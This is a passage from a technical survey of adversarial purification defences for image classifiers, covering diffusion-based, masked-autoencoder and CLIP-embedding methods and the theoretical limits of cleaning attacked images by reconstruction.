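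The box keeps PixelDefend's output close to the input. This prevents a common failure of Defense-GAN, whose output always lies in the range of the generator but may look nothing like the input. PixelDefend's output may still be improbable, and on average the cleaned images remained less probable than unperturbed ones. A small box may leave the perturbation in place, while a very large one would turn every picture into the same highly probable image. An adaptive version leaves an image alone if its probability is above a threshold, but Song and colleagues set that threshold using knowledge of the likely attacks.

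Song and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against four kinds of attack at a budget of 8/255 and reported the lowest accuracy across the attacks. PixelDefend raised this figure from 0% to 46% for a ResNet, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. For a ResNet trained on FGSM images, it raised the lowest accuracy from 0% to 69%. Song and colleagues suggest that PixelDefend cleans images imperfectly and that adversarial training helps the classifier tolerate the remaining perturbation.

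These attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by unrolling the greedy procedure. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours the attack returned 100 images identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find, but an attack that doesn't change the image gives little evidence about whether such examples exist. They released their code and invited others to try, and attackers later defeated PixelDefend by approximating the gradients.

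## Adding noise or hiding patches before reconstructing

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend look for a cleaner image near the one they receive, but most recent purifiers first damage the image by adding random noise or hiding some of its patches. A generative model then fills in what is missing, using what it learned from clean images. The damage is meant to destroy the attacker's faint pattern but leave enough of the picture to show what it contains. These are still reconstruction defences, because the classifier labels $g(x)$ in place of $x$. In an autoencoder, a short code limits how much information passes through. Here the noise or mask sets that limit, so the network can be large and accurate.

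### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels. Its forward process mixes an image with more and more Gaussian noise as time $t$ runs from 0 to 1, until only noise is left. Its reverse process removes the noise a little at a time. The model generates a new image by running the reverse process from pure noise at $t = 1$. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) instead start the reverse process partway, from a noisy copy of the received image. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) credits them with the first defence of this kind and notes that Blau and colleagues developed a very similar one at the same time.

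Nie and colleagues call their defence DiffPure. It needs no attacked images and no retraining of the classifier, and they used diffusion models that others had already trained. Given a received image $x'$, DiffPure first computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x' + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\;n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}.$$

The function $\beta$ sets how fast the forward process adds noise, and $t^*$ is the time at which the process stops. Against L-infinity attacks, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. With the usual schedule, in which $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20, $t^* = 0.1$ reduces the image's contrast to 95% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, for pixel values between −1 and 1. That standard deviation is about five times the largest change an attack with a budget of 8/255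 can make to any value, which is 0.063 on the same scale.

DiffPure then runs the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0 in steps of $\Delta = 0.001$:

$$x_{t - \Delta} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\Delta\,\big[x_t + 2\,s_\theta(x_t, t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;n_t.$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, which is the direction in which noisy images become more probable. A denoising autoencoder estimates the same direction at a single noise level. Each step restores a little contrast, moves the image along the score and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The fresh noise makes the output a random draw from the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Nie and colleagues also tried a deterministic reverse process, which was slightly more accurate on clean images but much easier to attack.

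Training at many noise levels also avoids having to choose a single one, which Alain and Bengio found difficult. DiffPure first uses the blurred estimates from high noise to settle the overall layout, then finishes with the precise estimates from low noise.

The reverse process takes about 100 network passes at $t^* = 0.1$ and about 150 at $t^* = 0.15$. Cleaning and classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 10.6 seconds on a V100 GPU, compared with 0.055 seconds for classification alone. Clean accuracy was 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and 67.8% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

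### Clean and attacked images draw together

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after the forward process has run to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. Nie and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t}\big\|\nabla \log p_t(x) - \nabla \log q_t(x)\big\|^2 \le 0.$$

The right-hand side is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so more noise always makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart. The proof uses the equation for how noise spreads out a probability density, then integrates by parts. It assumes the densities are smooth and fall off quickly, but it assumes nothing about the attack.

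The theorem doesn't establish how close the distributions are by time $t^*$. A calculation for a single image suggests that a lot of the perturbation can remain. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the perturbation still has an L2 size of about 3.3 at $t^* = 0.1$. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 along any one direction, including that of the perturbation. Someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could therefore detect the perturbation at ten standard deviations. As in the addition argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the small changes add up across the image, while DiffPure's noise mostly cancels.

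So the denoiser has to remove much of the perturbation by discarding patterns that clean images don't contain. In the earlier example, clean images vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. With the noise of $t^* = 0.1$, the average output keeps about 90% of a perturbation along the first direction and 0.1% of one along the second. More noise would reduce both shares, but it would also remove more of the true content along the first direction, which the reverse process would replace with random but plausible values.

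A second theorem concerns this cost. If the network's score estimates are bounded, then with high probability the output $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\;C_1 + \gamma\,C_2, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds,$$

where $C_1$ depends mainly on the number of pixels and $C_2$ on the bound on the score. Both noise terms grow with $t^*$, so the bound is smallest when the defence does nothing. It is a warning against too much noise, not evidence that DiffPure removes a perturbation. It is also loose: on CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$, the middle term alone is more than 26, while the perturbation's size is at most 3.5.

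### When the reverse process returns another class

Even if the noise made clean and attacked images indistinguishable, the output could be a natural-looking image of the wrong thing. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this purification error in *NADD*. They illustrate it with one-dimensional data in two equally common clusters, centred at 1 and −1. The noise added in the forward process can move a point from the cluster at 1 towards −1. If the point moves far enough, the reverse process takes it to the cluster at −1.

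The chance that a point ends up in the wrong cluster is easy to calculate if both clusters are very narrow and the reverse process is deterministic, because the sign of the noisy value then determines the cluster. With DiffPure's noise schedule, the chance is about 0.2% at $t^* = 0.1$, 21% at 0.3 and 38% at 0.5. These errors occur without an attacker, so clean images have the same risk.

Photographs tolerate more noise than single numbers do because two classes usually differ at many pixels. Those differences add up, as the parts of a perturbation do, while the noise partly cancels. The defender needs enough noise for the denoiser to remove the perturbation but keep the content. For photographs of faces, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.4 or 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they found that clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell.

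One way to allow more noise is to guide the reverse process with the received image. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* describes two methods that do this. But the received image contains the perturbation, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that one of them, GDMP, pulls the output so close to that image that the perturbation comes back.

Their own defence, NADD, adds far more noise and limits the steering. On CIFAR-10 they used a noise level of 16. On the same scale, DiffPure's at $t^* = 0.1$ is about 0.34. Almost nothing recognisable remains at 16, so the content has to come back from the received image during the reverse process. NADD does this by averaging. If $d_i$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, the corrected result is

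$$\hat{x}_i = (1 - w_i)\,d_i + w_i\,(x' + u).$$

Here $u$ is a shift in a random direction, with a random length between a minimum and a maximum. The target therefore lies in a ring around the received image, close enough to keep the content but, Nguyen and colleagues hope, far enough away to leave out the perturbation. The weight $w_i$ shrinks as the noise decreases and is zero below a chosen noise level, so the remaining steps are ordinary denoising.

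Stopping the correction early seems to matter more than the ring. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the correction to the end, accuracy under attack dropped almost to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation. A random shift in 3,072 dimensions has almost no component along the attacker's direction, so it cancels little of the perturbation. With 38 steps, their theorem about the ring guarantees only that the output has at least a 0.5% chance of staying outside the inner edge.

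NADD uses a newer type of diffusion model that needs fewer steps. It cleaned an ImageNet image in 29 steps and 1.08 seconds, while DiffPure took 4.13 seconds on the same kind of processor. NADD's clean accuracy was 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet.

### Hiding patches

A masked autoencoder cuts an image into patches, hides some of them at random and learns to predict the hidden ones from the rest. It does this with attention. For each patch it is working on, the network scores how relevant every other patch is, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

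$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Each row of $Q$ describes the information relevant to a patch, each row of $K$ describes the information a patch contains, and $d$ is the number of entries in each row. The prediction combines information from the patches according to these weights.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that small perturbations badly disturb these weights. In one example, the network had to restore a patch showing the hole in a roll of tape. With the clean image, it relied mostly on a similar hole elsewhere in the picture and on the surrounding patches, but with the attacked image, it relied on distant patches of different colours and shapes. A perturbation alters both $Q$ and $K$, and the softmax amplifies changes in their product. For example, if two patches have scores of 5 and 3, their weights are 88% and 12%, but moving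 each score by 1 towards the other makes the weights equal.

Dou and colleagues give a lower bound on how much a perturbation changes the attention weights, and another on how much that change raises the reconstruction error. The first bound relies on approximations that the final inequality does not account for, so their measurements are better evidence. On 150 images from three datasets, the attention weights changed sharply even under small perturbations, and the reconstruction error rose with them.

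AMRM-Pure uses this sensitivity without ever handing the filled-in picture to the classifier. It keeps the received image and adjusts its pixels until the network can predict hidden patches well:

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big)\Big).$$

This is PGD used for defense. $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the error on the hidden patches, $\lambda$ is the step size, and a clipping rule limits the total change. Kalaria and colleagues adjusted images in a similar way, but their autoencoder received the whole image as input. Ideally, the defender would match the attention weights of the clean image, but only the attacker has that image. A low prediction error is an imperfect substitute because a wrong but predictable image also has a low error.

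Attention seems to be important here. When Dou and colleagues replaced the masked autoencoder with a convolutional network that also fills in hidden regions, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.6% to 82.6%, and most of the protection disappeared. The best results came from MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also trains with hidden patches. Clean accuracy with MaskDiT was 92.0%, compared with 96.8% for the undefended classifier.

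### Distilling many steps into a few

A diffusion purifier is slow because each small step needs another network pass. A consistency model learns to skip most of them. Its training requires the same answer from every point along a denoising path,

$$f_\theta(x_t, t) = f_\theta(x_{t'}, t') \quad \text{for all } t, t',$$

and that answer is the start of the path, where there is no noise. The trained model can therefore jump from a noisy image to a clean one in a few passes, or even one.

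For purification, this creates a problem. The path behind a noisy attacked image starts at the attacked image, so a perfect consistency model would restore the perturbation along with everything else. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, change the path. They work in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs its diffusion process on compressed images. If $z_0$ is the clean latent code and $\epsilon_a$ the perturbation of it, the training points are

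$$\tilde{z}_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;n + c_t\,\epsilon_a, \qquad c_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{r_t}{r_T}, \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t} - 1.$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ corresponds to DiffPure's $\alpha(t)$, and $r_t$ grows with the share of noise in the mixture. At $t = T$, the noisiest step, the coefficient $c_t$ is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, the same as it would be for a noisy attacked image. At $t = 0$, $c_t$ is zero, so the path ends at the clean code. A second loss term compares the model's output directly with the clean code.

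DBLP is therefore partly a denoiser trained on pairs of attacked and clean images. The attacked images came from PGD with a budget of 4/255 against one ResNet-50, so DBLP's training, unlike DiffPure's, depends on a particular attack.

Taking fewer steps also loses detail, so Huang and colleagues give the model a map of the image's edges. They extract edges from several blurred copies of the received image and favour the maps that best match the received image's brightness changes. The blurring is meant to keep the perturbation out of the map, but the map still comes from an image the attacker controls.

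DBLP takes about 0.2 seconds per image, while Huang and colleagues measured about 53 seconds for DiffPure. Timings for DiffPure vary widely between papers, so only comparisons within one paper are very informative. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 78.2% with DBLP and 80.6% without a defence.

### Cleaning the embedding instead of the pixels

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) protects CLIP without producing a picture. CLIP is a model that turns images and text into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. It classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the phrase whose embedding has the most similar direction.

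One version, CLIPure-Diff, resembles diffusion purification. It adds noise to the embedding, measures how well a diffusion model for embeddings predicts that noise, and moves the embedding in the direction that improves the prediction. The other, CLIPure-Cos, uses no noise, mask or generative model, so it is only loosely related to the other methods. It moves the embedding's direction towards that of the text prompt "a photo of a.", which leaves out the class name. Zhang and colleagues use similarity to this prompt to measure how natural an image is.

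The defence uses embeddings because clean and attacked images were much easier to tell apart there than in pixel space. But the attacks in that comparison targeted plain CLIP, so they were bound to move the embeddings. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to keep the similarity to the blank phrase high.

A short calculation shows how little CLIPure-Cos can change. Let $u$, $v_c$ and $v_0$ be the embeddings of the image, the phrase for class $c$ and the blank phrase, all scaled to length 1. Each step adds a multiple of $v_0 - (u \cdot v_0)\,u$ to $u$, so the final embedding is proportional to $a u + b v_0$ for some numbers $a$ and $b$. The score of class $c$ is then proportional to

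$$a\,(u \cdot v_c) + b\,(v_0 \cdot v_c).$$

If the steps are small enough to keep $a$ positive, the defence only adds a bonus to each class. The image affects the size of the bonuses but not their proportions. The defence can't correct the label if the attacker has given the wrong class a bigger lead than the bonuses can overcome.

Zhang and colleagues report high accuracy under attack, but they state that their test setup obscured the gradients and wasn't a genuine adaptive attack. CLIPure-Cos was slightly more accurate than plain CLIP on clean images, scoring 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on ImageNet, and took 1.14 times as long.

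### Compared with a GAN search

A GAN search builds the whole picture from a code, while a diffusion purifier starts from a noisy copy of the image and keeps most of its layout. The difference matters most for varied photographs. On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN's clean accuracy was 44%, about half of DiffPure's. On faces, which GANs model well, Nie and colleagues found that the GAN search had the higher clean accuracy. A classifier that checks for glasses was right on 97.8% of clean images after a 500-step search through StyleGAN2, a strong face generator, and on 93.9% after DiffPure with $t^* = 0.4$.

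| Method | What it discards | What is random | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | Everything the generator can't produce | Starting codes | About 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward |
| DiffPure | Detail that the denoiser can't recover from the noise | Noise added at the start and at every reverse step | About 100 (CIFAR-10) or 150 (ImageNet), all forward |
| NADD | Almost everything at first, though the correction brings much of it back | Starting noise, the shift $u$ and optional noise in the reverse process | 29 steps on ImageNet, with one or two forward passes each |
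| AMRM-Pure | Pixel patterns that make hidden patches hard to predict | Which patches are hidden | At least one forward and one backward per adjustment |
| DBLP | Detail lost to compression and noise | Added noise | An encoder, a few denoising passes and a decoder |
| CLIPure-Cos | Part of the embedding's original direction | Nothing | One through CLIP's image encoder, then vector arithmetic |

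## Why reconstruction loses information

Nearly all of these defences build the picture they pass to the classifier from the received image alone, sometimes with the help of random numbers. That limits what cleaning can achieve. The true label $y$, the clean image $x$, the attacked image $x'$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ form a chain:

$$y \to x \to x' \to \hat{x} = g(x').$$

The mutual information $I(y; x')$ measures how much, on average, $x'$ reduces uncertainty about the label. The data processing inequality states that no processing of $x'$ can increase it:

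$$I(y; \hat{x}) \le I(y; x').$$

To prove this, write the information that $x'$ and $\hat{x}$ jointly hold about the label in two ways, as $I(y; x') + I(y; \hat{x} \mid x')$ and as $I(y; \hat{x}) + I(y; x' \mid \hat{x})$. Given $x'$, the reconstruction adds nothing about the label, so $I(y; \hat{x} \mid x') = 0$ and

$$I(y; \hat{x}) = I(y; x') - I(y; x' \mid \hat{x}).$$

The last term, which is never negative, is the label information that reconstruction loses. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) uses the same inequality to put an upper bound on the label information in anything a network computes from an image.

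No such limit applies to the attacker's step. With label leaking, $x'$ may even reveal more about $y$ than $x$ does.

### What cleaning can still gain

A classifier doesn't use all the information in its input. A digit classifier trained only on white digits on black may do badly on photographic negatives of those images, even though the negatives contain the same information. Inverting the pixels restores the accuracy without adding information. A reconstruction defence can help in the same way, by converting the input into a form that a fixed classifier handles well.

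Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, make this precise for two classes. If the classes have shares $P_1$ and $P_2$ and produce image $x$ with probabilities $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach is

$$\epsilon = \sum_x \min\big[P_1\,p_1(x),\; P_2\,p_2(x)\big].$$

They prove that this error never falls when a random process degrades an image, or when a restoration method then processes the result. It stays the same only if no degraded image can come from two originals whose most likely classes differ. Restoration can therefore lose a lot of information without harming classification.

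Liu and colleagues conclude that when it is known how the images were degraded, it is better to train a classifier on degraded images than to restore them. Restoration makes sense when the degradation is unknown and the classifier is fixed, and it should then aim for low classification error. For attacked images, the closest equivalent to training on degraded images is adversarial training, although an attacker, unlike camera noise, can adapt to whatever classifier the defender trains.

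Some errors are unavoidable whatever the method. Suppose a clean image of class A and a clean image of class B differ by at most $2\epsilon$ at every pixel. The image halfway between them is within $\epsilon$ of both, so an attacker can submit it in place of either. A deterministic rule always gives this image the same label, so it is wrong in at least one of the two cases. A random rule does no better, because its probabilities of answering A and B add up to at most 1. In the extreme case, $\epsilon = 0.5$ on a 0-to-1 pixel scale lets an attacker turn any image into the uniform grey one that Mądry and colleagues warned about.

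At the usual perturbation budgets, information lost to the attack itself can't be the main problem. A person can still recognise a CIFAR-10 photograph after a change of 8/255, so the image still contains enough information to identify its class. When a defence fails at these budgets, either the reconstruction $g$ has discarded that information or the classifier can't use what is left.

Defences that add noise can create the overlap themselves. In *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, Yan, Lai and Liao (2026) made two copies of a clean MNIST digit 1 and added heavy noise to each independently, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 per pixel. The same autoencoder turned one copy into something like a 1 and the other into something like a 7. Their theory treats the data as several manifolds that cross. Near a crossing, noise can hide which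 manifold an image came from, which adds an error proportional to the share of clean images there. In a test with two crossing lines, the denoiser moved points onto the wrong line most often near the crossing.

### Keeping 100 of 784 dimensions

A linear reconstruction model shows the other losses clearly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training images vary most. A projection $P$ keeps an image's components along the top $k$ directions and sets the rest to zero. Measuring images from their average, the output is

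$$P(x + \delta) = Px + P\delta.$$

Keeping 100 of 784 dimensions removes all true detail outside those 100. It also removes most random noise, leaving about 36% of its length, but removes none of a perturbation chosen inside the 100 dimensions. The same is true of the search over a flat generator range.

The figure for random noise also applies to neural networks. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, prove that an autoencoder with a code of length $k$ reduces the squared length of Gaussian noise to a fraction of order $k/n$ if it doesn't amplify its input much. They prove a similar rate for searching a generator's range if the generator has random weights and its layers grow fast enough. For data on a $d$-dimensional manifold in $D$ dimensions, Yan and colleagues find a leftover error of order $d/D$ times the squared length of the noise.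 A shorter code removes more noise, but Heckel and colleagues note that a model that can't represent the original image also removes part of the signal.

All these results are for noise unrelated to the network. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small changes add up shows how much it matters whether the noise is related to the network. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of equal size $m$ and varying sign, and the 100 directions are random relative to those weights. The table gives the approximate shift in the sum when each pixel changes by $\epsilon$.

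| How the signs of the changes are chosen | Shift without projection | Shift after projection |
|---|---|---|
| At random (typical size) | $28\,\epsilon m$ | $10\,\epsilon m$ |
| Against the classifier alone | $784\,\epsilon m$ | $100\,\epsilon m$ |
| Against the projection and classifier together | $230\,\epsilon m$ | $220\,\epsilon m$ |

For the last row, the attacker replaces the weights $w$ with $Pw$ and follows the signs of $Pw$. The projection weakens the best available attack from 784 to about 220, but this is still about 22 times as strong as random noise of the same size, so testing with random noise reveals almost nothing about security. The attack would be stronger against a classifier that relies mainly on the directions PCA keeps.

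Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, tested PCA as a defence by retraining the classifier on projected data. Accuracy on clean data usually fell by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points. They report that a white-box attacker needed about twice the resources to succeed, but concede that the defence doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes targeted attacks on 26 models with this defence. It reports that PCA made a small fully connected MNIST network more robust, but still less robust than an undefended convolutional network, and that PCA gave no benefit to convolutional networks.

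### Two kinds of error that pull against each other

The difference between the reconstruction of an attacked image and the clean original splits into two parts:

$$g(x') - x = \underbrace{g(x') - g(x)}_{\text{residual perturbation}} + \underbrace{g(x) - x}_{\text{fidelity loss}}.$$

The residual perturbation is the part of the attack that remains after reconstruction, and the fidelity loss is the error $g$ introduces even on a clean image. The fidelity loss is zero if $g$ returns its input unchanged, and the residual perturbation is zero if $g$ returns the same output for every input.

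Between these extremes, consider one direction in which clean images vary with standard deviation $s$ and the attacker adds a change of size $b$. If $g$ multiplies everything along that direction by $a$, the average squared error is

$$a^2 b^2 + (1 - a)^2 s^2.$$

The first term is the residual perturbation and the second is the fidelity loss. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 increases the first and decreases the second, and their total is lowest at $a = s^2/(s^2 + b^2)$. With $s = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, that gives $a = 0.8$, which leaves an error of 0.4 from the surviving attack and a typical error of 0.2 from lost content. If clean images hardly vary along a direction, $g$ can delete it with almost no fidelity loss. Removing the attack conflicts with keeping content along directions where clean images vary more, and the attacker has every reason to use those.

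A neural network can make fidelity loss hard to separate from the surviving perturbation. DISCO makes nearly the same correction to clean and attacked images, so the whole perturbation counts as surviving under the definition above, even though an equal and opposite fidelity loss cancels it.

In diffusion purifiers, the noise level sets the balance between removing the perturbation and preserving the image, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes. *LoRID* (2024) measures this balance by the signal-to-noise ratio, $\bar\alpha_t/(1 - \bar\alpha_t)$, and shows that even a perfect denoiser makes larger errors as the ratio falls. With DiffPure's usual schedule, the ratio falls from about 8.6 at $t^* = 0.1$ to 3.7 at 0.15 and 0.66 at 0.3. When there is too much noise, the reverse process starts returning images of other classes, which is the purification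 error that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

#### How much a small residue matters

*Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) uses the same weighted sum as Goodfellow and colleagues to relate an attack's strength to the size of the remaining perturbation. Shrinking the perturbation everywhere to a fraction $s$ of its size leaves a fraction $s$ of its effect. For example, if a denoiser reduces a change of 16 brightness levels to one level, a sixteenth of the effect remains. Removing the perturbation completely from some pixels, so that a fraction $s$ of them keep their full change, is expected to leave the same fraction of the effect.

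They conclude that a purifier has to remove the perturbation completely, which the linear model doesn't quite support. A label changes only when the shift exceeds the classifier's margin, its lead for the right class. If a purifier leaves a sixteenth of the perturbation, the attack still succeeds when the original shift was twenty times the margin, but not when it was twice the margin. In real networks, though, the remainder can do more damage than the linear model predicts, because of the error amplification that Liao and colleagues measured. Liu, Lian and colleagues' method redraws each patch from other patches, so that a patch's own perturbation can't simply pass through. It also made a ResNet mislabel about 12% of the clean images that the network had previously classified correctly.

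#### How fidelity loss uses up the safety margin

A theorem from Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), puts both errors into one formula. Suppose an ideal, human-level classifier gives the right label to everything within distance $\tau$ of a clean image, and an autoencoder reproduces that clean image with an error of at most $\kappa \le \tau$. Suppose also that a classifier working on the latent code always agrees with what a person would see in the decoded picture. Then some purifier makes the system robust to every perturbation of size up to

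$$\frac{\tau - \kappa}{2}.$$

The purifier searches for a correction, no larger than this radius, that reduces the reconstruction error to at most $\kappa$. At least one exists, since reversing the attack would meet both conditions. The attack and the correction together move the image by at most $\tau - \kappa$, and decoding moves it by at most another $\kappa$. The decoded image is therefore within $\tau$ of the original and has the right label, even if the correction does not exactly undo the attack.

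With $\tau = 0.3$, a perfect autoencoder gives a radius of 0.15, an error of 0.1 reduces it to 0.1, and an error of 0.3 reduces it to zero. Half the margin is lost even with perfect reconstruction, because the purifier has no information about the attack's direction and might move the image further that way. The weak point is the assumption that the classifier and decoder agree. Yang and colleagues have no human-level classifier to check this with, so they can only encourage agreement in training.

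### Blur and invented detail

Part of the fidelity loss comes from the training objective. Expected squared error is lowest when the output is the average of the possible clean images, which is often not a valid image itself. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) gives the example of a signal that is always −1, 0 or 1, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the three values are equally common and the receiver gets 0.5, the estimate that minimizes expected squared error is about 0.27, a value the signal never takes. With noisy MNIST digits, the same averaging produces blurry grey strokes.

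Blur makes reconstructed digits harder to classify. A digit that might be a 3 or an 8 comes out as a 3 with a faint left side. The faintness may still indicate how likely the 8 is, but a classifier trained on sharp digits hasn't learned to use it.

Choosing the most probable image avoids averaging but causes a different distortion. In the three-valued example, if −1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, the most probable answer is never 0. Blau and Michaeli added blank images to MNIST, and as the noise grew, the most probable answer was blank more often.

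A GAN's discriminator penalises both faults, but realism has a price. Blau and Michaeli separate distortion, the average difference from the true original, from perceptual quality, which depends only on how closely the distribution of outputs $p_{\hat{x}}$ matches that of natural images $p_x$. The best match available at a given distortion $D$ is

$$P(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x')} d\big(p_x, p_{\hat{x}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x, \hat{x})\big] \le D,$$

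where $\Delta$ measures distortion and $d$ the mismatch between distributions. They prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows and, for most common choices of $d$, that the curve is convex. Close to the curve, a method can get sharper only by getting less accurate, or the reverse. The result holds for any distortion measure, including distances between network features, though they found the conflict milder for measures that capture meaning.

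Perfect realism requires at most twice the mean squared error of the blurry average. A method can achieve it at exactly twice that error by drawing its output at random from the clean images that could have produced the received one, weighted by their probability. The original and the output are then two independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared distance between two such draws is twice the distribution's variance, and that variance is the error of the blurry average.

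The full price is often lower. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates a formula that Freirich and colleagues proved in 2021, with the mismatch $P$ measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2.$$

Here $D^*$ is the distortion of the blurry average and $P^*$ is its mismatch. If $D^* = 1$ and $P^* = 0.6$, eliminating the mismatch to achieve perfect realism raises the distortion to 1.36, but halving the mismatch raises it only to 1.09.

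Blau and Michaeli reached different points on the curve by training a GAN denoiser on noisy digits and varying the weight of the discriminator's term in the loss. The outputs went from "blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate". APE-GAN's loss has the same form.

A sharp reconstruction can cause more classification errors than a blurry one. Suppose the received image leaves a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of an 8. Always answering 3 is wrong 40% of the time. Drawing one realistic digit at random according to those chances and labelling it is wrong whenever the draw differs from the truth, which happens 48% of the time. As the more likely digit becomes nearly certain, the error rate from a single draw approaches twice that of always choosing the more likely digit, the same factor as for squared error. Taking a majority vote over many draws removes most of the extra error but requires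 running the purifier many times.

These theorems assume that damage to the image follows fixed probabilities. That describes the noise a diffusion purifier adds, but not an attacker who chooses the change. Realism also brings a security problem of its own. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, study restorers that always give the same output for the same input. They prove that the closer such a restorer comes to outputs that are both realistic and consistent with the input, the more sharply its output must be able to change with the input:

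$$\mathrm{Lip}(g) \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2.$$

$\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change, $W$ is the distance between the distribution of input-output pairs and that of real degraded-original pairs, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are constants that depend on the problem. Each input could have come from many originals. A restorer that uses no random numbers can reproduce that variety only by mapping nearly identical inputs to very different outputs, and an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. Ohayon and colleagues confirmed the pattern on super-resolution networks, which enlarge small images. The theorem does not apply to restorers that use random numbers, such as DiffPure.

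### Faint patterns that predict the class

So far, lost content has meant content that a person might miss. A classifier may also depend on patterns that nobody can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial perturbations work by changing faint patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)] \ge \rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

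$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,\phi(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Useful features that fail this second test are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a classifier learns both kinds.

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard classifier assigned it another class $t$, then relabelled the image as $t$. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when $t$ was random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When $t$ depended on the true class (for example, every dog became a cat), a classifier relying on visible content would have learned the wrong answers, yet accuracy was 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify unattacked images.

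Removing faint patterns that help identify an image's class lowers accuracy, even if the reconstructed image looks perfect. Suppose a shape feature averages +1.28 for one class and −1.28 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. Shape alone gives 90% accuracy. Adding 784 faint features that average ±0.05, each with the same noise level, raises the best classifier's accuracy to 97%. An attacker who shifts each faint feature by 0.1 can reverse them all and cut that accuracy to 43%. If a reconstruction model erases the faint features, accuracy is 90% with or without the attack. In this example, defending against the attack lowers accuracy on clean images by seven points even when the reconstruction works as intended.

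It is uncertain how far this explains real perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use such features. Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the training set with random labels and accounts for a small part of the accuracy of a classifier trained on it. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training doesn't find such a classifier.

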